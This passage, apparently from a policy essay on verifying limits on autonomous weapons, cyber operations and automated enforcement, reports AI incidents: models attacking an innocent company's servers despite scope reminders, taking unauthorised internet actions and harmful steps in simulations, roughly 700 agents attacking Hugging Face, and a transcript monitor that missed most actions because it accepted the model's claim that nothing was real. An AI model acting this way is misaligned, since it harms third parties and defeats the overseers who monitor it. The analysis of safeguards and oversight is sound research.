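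Reminders of the rules worked better, but not for long. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder that only the named systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

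A denial-only limit has the same weakness if it depends on the AI system's assessment of the situation. The rule "Attack the drone unless a person is beside it" fails when the software fails to detect someone there. The rule "Disable only the adversary's servers" would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which treated an innocent company's server as part of the exercise. Limits such as a metal stop or a gateway that blocks outside addresses are more reliable because they work even when the system is wrong about its surroundings.

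The incidents also make simulated tests harder to interpret. In Anthropic's later replications, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these tests don't measure how often they would do the same when they knew the targets were real. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than in ordinary use.

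One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Inspectors should likewise judge a weapon's actions before they read its explanation for them.

The models in these incidents were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic found that its standard filters against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and keeping the test machines offline would have prevented all four. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had connected it deliberately, not by mistake.

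### What can outsiders see afterwards?

Investigators of a drone strike can examine wreckage, injuries and video. Wreckage can reveal the warhead and the sensors, but rarely what the software was aiming at. A dead pilot beside a smashed antenna could be the target or a collateral casualty. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, against retreating fighters. The panel identified the weapon but did not establish whether one had attacked anybody without an operator. Patterns are more informative than single strikes. If a system that supposedly attacks only equipment repeatedly kills people far from any equipment, its owner will struggle to explain the deaths.

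Cyber investigators usually have better records, because the defender, the target and the hosting company may each keep logs of the same connection that the others cannot alter. The logs can show which commands ran on which machine, and so whether a defender disabled only the attacking server or also erased payroll records. Even so, Microsoft and No-IP disagreed about how many hostnames were malicious.

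Content enforcement produces the most public data. Anyone can search the EU's database to count the accounts a platform has closed by automated means. But the platforms write those entries themselves, and the database doesn't include the posts, so outsiders can't check whether a closure was justified. It also leaves out referrals to the police. In the United States, the form companies use to report child abuse to NCMEC has a field for whether the company viewed the file. Auditors could use this field to check whether people review reports before companies send them, though a company could fill it in falsely.

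AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their systems, on varying terms. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found about 700 agents had taken part, when people had previously believed it was one or two. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

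Other reviewers have had less freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's own report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Armies would probably redact more, since an enemy could use a target profile to design a disguise.

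### Would partial checks deter cheating?

Sceptics conclude that a denial-only limit is impractical to verify. Inspectors cannot see a system's software from the outside, and an update could change it the day after they approve the system. A government that expects to lose a war also has little reason to keep its interceptors harmless to infantry.

Gubrud and Altmann reply in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that the checks don't have to be complete. They expect that proof after an attack, routine inspections and ordinary intelligence would together make cheating too risky to be worth the uncertain military benefits. Large programmes are especially hard to hide, because an army has to develop and test a weapon before relying on it.

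Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose investigators expose only 2 per cent of violations. A single violation would almost certainly go unnoticed, but the chance of exposing at least one in 100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Partial checks are therefore much better at exposing a policy of attacking people than at exposing an isolated attack. They are weakest against an army that keeps a second target list ready for one decisive battle, because 100 violations could occur before anyone investigates the first.

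Exposure also has to have consequences for the violator. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers without formal checks. But armies had never relied on those weapons, whereas Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines despite the Mine Ban Treaty. A company that lets its software refer users to the police without review has more to fear from exposure than a state does, because regulators can fine it and courts can order it to stop.
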